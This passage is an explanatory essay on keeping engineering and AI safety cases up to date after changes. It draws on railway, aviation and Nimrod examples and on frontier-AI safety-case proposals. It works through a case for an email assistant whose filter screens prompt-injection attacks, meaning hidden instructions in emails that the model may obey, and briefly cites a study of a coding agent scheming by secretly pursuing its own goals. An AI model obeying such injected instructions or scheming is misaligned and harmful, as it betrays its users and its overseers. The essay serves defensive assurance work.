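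An update to a system can invalidate its safety case because the supporting tests used the earlier version. A case can also fail when the system stays the same. Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a case written before a system starts operating relies partly on predictions, so later experience will almost inevitably require changes to the case. For example, engineers may assume that train drivers respond to a warning buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may start cancelling it out of habit, and the assumption no longer holds.

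### Updating the case during operation

The duty to revise safety cases is much older than current AI systems. British railway regulations of 1994 required operators to revise theirs "whenever it is appropriate", but Kelly and McDermid found that such rules contained little advice on how to do it.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to data from the working system. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a four-step cycle in which engineers identify the most important uncertainties in the argument, monitor data about them, analyse what the data mean for each claim, and respond by changing the system or the case.

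Software can carry out some of the responses. Suppose a safety case for an aircraft system assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If monitoring shows heavier traffic, the software could remove the part of the argument that depends on this assumption. It could also assign an engineer an urgent task whenever confidence in a claim falls below a set level.

The 2015 paper used an aviation example to set out these principles. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications were still scarce.

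### Finding the evidence that a change affects

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that helps engineers find the evidence in a safety case that a change affects. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and machine learning to brake for obstacles. A vehicle that is safe in one factory may be unsafe in another with narrower corridors or faster traffic, so moving it could invalidate part of its safety case.

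Engineers start by turning each piece of evidence and each assumption into a number or a logical formula. For instance, a case might claim that when the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it wastes time but endangers nobody. In simplified form, the formula behind that claim is:

If whatever is following the vehicle is at least its own braking distance behind, and the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the two will not touch before the vehicle has stopped.

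The engineers then attach *semantic tags* to the parts of the formula, such as "rear agent", "braking distance" and "false positive", and store everything in a database. If a new factory has heavier forklifts that take longer to stop, they can search the database for all the evidence tagged "braking distance". Software can recalculate some of the formulas with the new values, and evidence that no longer holds turns red in a diagram of the argument.

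A conditional formula like this one is true whenever its "if" part is false, as it is in a factory where forklift drivers follow too closely. The formula is then true however likely a collision is, so the safety case needs a separate check that drivers keep their distance.

If all the evidence still holds, engineers update the stored values and close the task, although Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence no longer holds, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Sometimes they have to rewrite the argument itself. Replacing a model that detects objects with one that labels every region of an image would require this, because the two models make different kinds of mistakes.

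Cheng and colleagues show one piece of evidence turning red in the prototype. They don't report how many affected pieces the queries found or missed, or how long the formulas and tags took to write.

### A six-node case for the email filter

The developer of the email filter could use the same method. An attack succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model then obeys the hidden instruction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 attacks, the filter caught 900 and the model obeyed 10 of the other 100. That is an overall success rate of 1%, and the developer has decided that 2% is the most it will accept. The case has six nodes:

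| Node | Content | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| A1, assumption | The assistant runs the snapshot of 3 March, with a filter threshold of 2.33 | snapshot, threshold |
| C1, main claim | At most 2% of attacks in the text of English emails succeed | |
| C2, claim | The filter catches about 90% of these attacks | |
| C3, claim | The model obeys about 10% of the attacks that the filter misses | |
| E1, evidence for C2 | The filter caught 900 of 1,000 attacks | snapshot, threshold |
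| E2, evidence for C3 | The model obeyed 10 of the 100 missed attacks | snapshot, threshold |

The developer links C2 to entry F2 in the register, which is the card's sentence "Catches 90% of the attacks in an English test set". Each piece of evidence also has a formula that is true only if the test used the snapshot and threshold in A1.

The developer replaces the underlying model and enters the new snapshot in A1. A query for "snapshot" returns E1 and E2. Both formulas are false because both tests used the old model, so the two nodes turn red before anyone has run a new test. C2 and C3 now have no evidence, and C1 has no support. The developer follows the link from C2 to the sentence on the card. Until someone repeats the test, the developer has to withdraw that sentence or state that it applies only to the old snapshot.

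Suppose the new model lowers every score by 0.5, as in the earlier example. When the developer repeats the test, the filter catches only 780 of the 1,000 attacks, so C2 and the card's sentence are false. Whether C1 also fails depends on how the new model responds to the other 220. If it still follows 10% of them, 22 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. That rate of 2.2% is above the limit, so the developer shouldn't release the update. If it follows only 5%, 11 succeed, and C1 still holds because the rate is 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval that ends just under 2%.

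In the second outcome, the assistant is safe enough but the card is wrong. Kelly and McDermid recommend building this kind of margin into a safety case. In their example, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a fault in the analysis tool, the test result still comfortably supports the claim. They compare the margin to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs damage before it reaches the passengers. A margin is good for safety, but it also removes the most pressing reason to correct a card, since the main claim still holds. The developer therefore still has to check the sentences linked to lower claims.

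The developer could repair the filter by lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.83, which would bring the catch rate back to 90% and false alarms back to 1%. The threshold is part of A1, so changing it makes E1 and E2 out of date again, and the developer has to repeat both tests. The developer can then state a 90% catch rate on the card again, for the new snapshot and threshold.

This case would not reveal every outdated sentence. The new model also cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.2%, which makes the card's claim about harmless prompts (F1) wrong. No node in the case covers false alarms, because a blocked email isn't the danger the case is about. The developer would still need the register to catch that error.

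### Three later designs

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects safety cases to *formal verification*, which uses mathematics to check every behaviour that a model of the system allows. Its example is an imagined robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot must visit the points in order, avoid forbidden areas and end its mission if the battery runs low. Software calculates the probability of various outcomes, and a plugin turns the results into part of a safety case. When the requirements or results change, the plugin rewrites that part.

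The framework also covers monitoring during operation and updates after release, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used during design. Engineers still have to link the results of one of the two verification tools by hand. Nobody appears to have applied the framework to a large language model. Doing so would be difficult because verification needs a precise description of what the system can do in each state. The framework might suit the ordinary software around a model, such as rules that block an agent from taking certain actions.

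*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses data from operation to update estimates of how often a component fails. It divides a machine's operating conditions into situations, each with its own failure estimate. If rain, wind and time of day can each take two values, there are eight situations. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides the result between the possible ones. For example, if the system estimates a 70% probability that it was raining when a failure occurred, 0.7 of the failure counts towards the estimates for rain and 0.3 towards those for dry weather.

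Each estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = W ÷ (number of observations + W)

W is usually the number of possible results, which is 2 if the component can only succeed or fail. In that case, the uncertainty is 20% after 8 observations and 2% after 98. To get an overall estimate, CUBICS weights each situation by how often it is likely to occur.

Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on artificial data with known failure rates, then on a model that detects people, bicycles and cars in road scenes. They used it for one component at a time and left systems with several components for later work. They did not test it on a language model.

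A similar record for the email filter would list separate catch rates for English and for other languages. If the overall rate fell, the developer could see whether the filter itself had changed or only the mix of attacks had.

To use CUBICS, the developer needs to know whether each result was right, but usually nobody records a failure when the filter misses an attack. CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, which is untrue when attackers adapt or the developer replaces the model. Suppose the filter had missed 1,000 of 10,000 attacks with the old model and then missed 22 of the first 100 with the new one. Pooling the results would give a miss rate of 10.1%, less than half the 22% rate with the new model. The developer would have to start a new count after each replacement.

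Defeater Cards are documents that record defeaters, much as model cards record facts about models. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria, grouped under what, when, who, why, where and how. Two of the criteria are especially useful for preventing drift. A card should link the defeater to the version of the system in which someone found it, and state what would require a new evaluation.

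A card for the email filter might state the defeater as "Unless someone replaces the model that the filter reads". It would name the engineer who raised it and the snapshot in use at the time, list E1 and E2 as the affected evidence, and require both tests to be rerun before any new snapshot goes live. Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for two cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines). They haven't yet studied whether the cards help other people maintain a safety case, and neither example was a language model.

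Some of this research uses language models to write defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers defeaters that a model wrote for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. In earlier work, two safety experts reviewed such defeaters and showed little agreement about their quality.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, came closer to applying defeaters to a language model. They developed a safety case for a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They studied the risk of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals, and considered what would happen if the agent became more capable during the period the case covered, or if someone discovered a problem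 after its code had reached customers. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show whether a company could keep such a case up to date for a real agent.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced models should write safety cases before major decisions such as a release. Model cards and safety frameworks often leave the reasoning unstated. For example, a card may report that a model scored below a dangerous level on a test without explaining why that level is the right one. A written argument lets reviewers look for gaps and see how the conclusion changes if a safeguard stops working. The format also lets developers adopt new methods without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its rules.

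They recommend that a safety case specify which later changes it covers and which require a new version. Their sketch of a case allows for one year of expected capability improvements, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. After release, the developer should keep comparing the case with real results. For example, if the case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share. The developer could update the case on a schedule, after an event such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, or both.

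But Buhl and colleagues didn't have a worked-out method for this. Their conclusion lists "when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment" as a subject for research.

Updating safety cases becomes more urgent as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A change to a filter doesn't affect that argument. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm, and any change to a filter, threshold or standing instruction could affect that argument.

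Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety researchers for adopting the term "safety case" but leaving out much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, and for which a successful test flight is only part of the argument for their safety.

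They also object to splitting a case into pieces, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other. In one published template, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, followed by evidence but no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, an engineer who changes the system can't tell whether the evidence still supports the claim.

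The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting a safety case during development and maintaining it afterwards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. Their example covers deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, with separate controls for development, release and the period after release. Its evidence comes from existing research, so it illustrates how to structure a safety case but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

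Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, which gives it a regular occasion to update its safety case. The EU's Code of Practice requires a Model Report that amounts to a safety case with some of its defeaters, since it must include the conditions under which its explanation of the risks would stop holding.

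In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote that frontier developers did not provide safety cases for their models that customers could build into the cases for their own products. A company that buys access to a model therefore can't trace how a change in the model affects its own safety claims, even if it maintains a good safety case for the rest of its product.

### The cost of upkeep

A safety case can be expensive to maintain. Jaradat and Bate (2016), in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, warn that seemingly minor changes can have a major impact because the parts of a safety case depend heavily on each other. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found that maintenance is mostly manual, costly and prone to error, and that methods for tracing changes tend to be too pessimistic.

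The email filter's case shows where the pessimism comes from. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, a change to an assumption casts doubt on every claim it applies to and on everything below those claims, so changing A1 casts doubt on all five other nodes. That is manageable with six nodes, but in a case with hundreds, an engineer could spend days confirming that most of them are fine. If the company adjusts its filters every day, the next change would come before the engineer had finished.

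Tags reduce the work by narrowing the search, and margins reduce the number of changes that reach the main claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest templates, and point out that a developer with good risk management already has to do most of the testing, so the extra work is mainly documentation. Their proposal covers only catastrophic risks from a handful of well-funded companies. For the maker of an email assistant, the only case worth maintaining may be a small one for the one or two most serious dangers, with the register covering the rest of the card.

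### Paper safety

A developer can also spend a lot on a safety case and learn nothing from it. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had concluded that it was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry into the loss of the aircraft and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said the aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", although 40% of the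 risks, including the one that caused the fire, had not been properly dealt with. In a passage of the review reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

The Nimrod safety case was wrong from the start, rather than through later drift, because it missed a dangerous design that was already decades old. Monthly updates would have helped only if someone had used them to look for dangers. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing safety cases set out to show that a system is safe, when they should be asking what might make it unsafe. The email filter's developer could make the same mistake by choosing easy attacks for E1, which would then stay green while real attackers got through.

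Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a related objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection only if the developer records unfavourable evidence as carefully as favourable evidence.

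Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". According to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues list the ministry among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases.

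Listing defeaters is a partial remedy, because it requires authors to write down how they could be wrong. But authors who believe a system is safe may list only the defeaters they can easily answer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that an outside organization could write a competing document arguing that the system is dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can produce safety cases that look coherent even though nobody responsible for the decision understands them. A plugin that rewrites the argument after every change carries a similar risk. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a release should show that they can explain the case, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge and revise the case, and state what they don't understand. The researchers have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

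There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that supporters have relied on theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Software can trace a change only along links that someone has entered. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a diagram of the argument shows only some of the dependencies, and that one piece of evidence may rely on another without a line between them. E2 relies on E1 in this way, because the attacks in E2 are the ones the filter missed in E1. If the developer had tagged E2 only with "snapshot", lowering the threshold would not have turned E2 red, even though a different threshold lets different attacks through.

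A change can also go unnoticed when the model named in an assumption changes but keeps its name. OpenAI kept the name GPT-5.4 when it fixed that model's image encoder. If A1 had listed the model by name, the formulas would have remained true even though the filter had started receiving different input. Only a scheduled test might then detect the effect.

Some changes don't correspond to any node. Adding voice messages to the email assistant would leave all six nodes green, because the main claim covers only text. As with the register, the developer could list the accepted types of input, in this case as another assumption, so that adding a new type would cast doubt on the main claim.

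Habli is fairly optimistic about such gaps because, he argues, accidents are rarely complete surprises: the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on someone's list of priorities. If so, developers can add many missing links by reading incident reports and customer complaints, and by asking operators what they have noticed. Kelly and McDermid also advise engineers to record their reasons whenever they decide that a change doesn't affect part of the argument. If that decision turns out to be wrong, the next engineer can find it and add the missing link.
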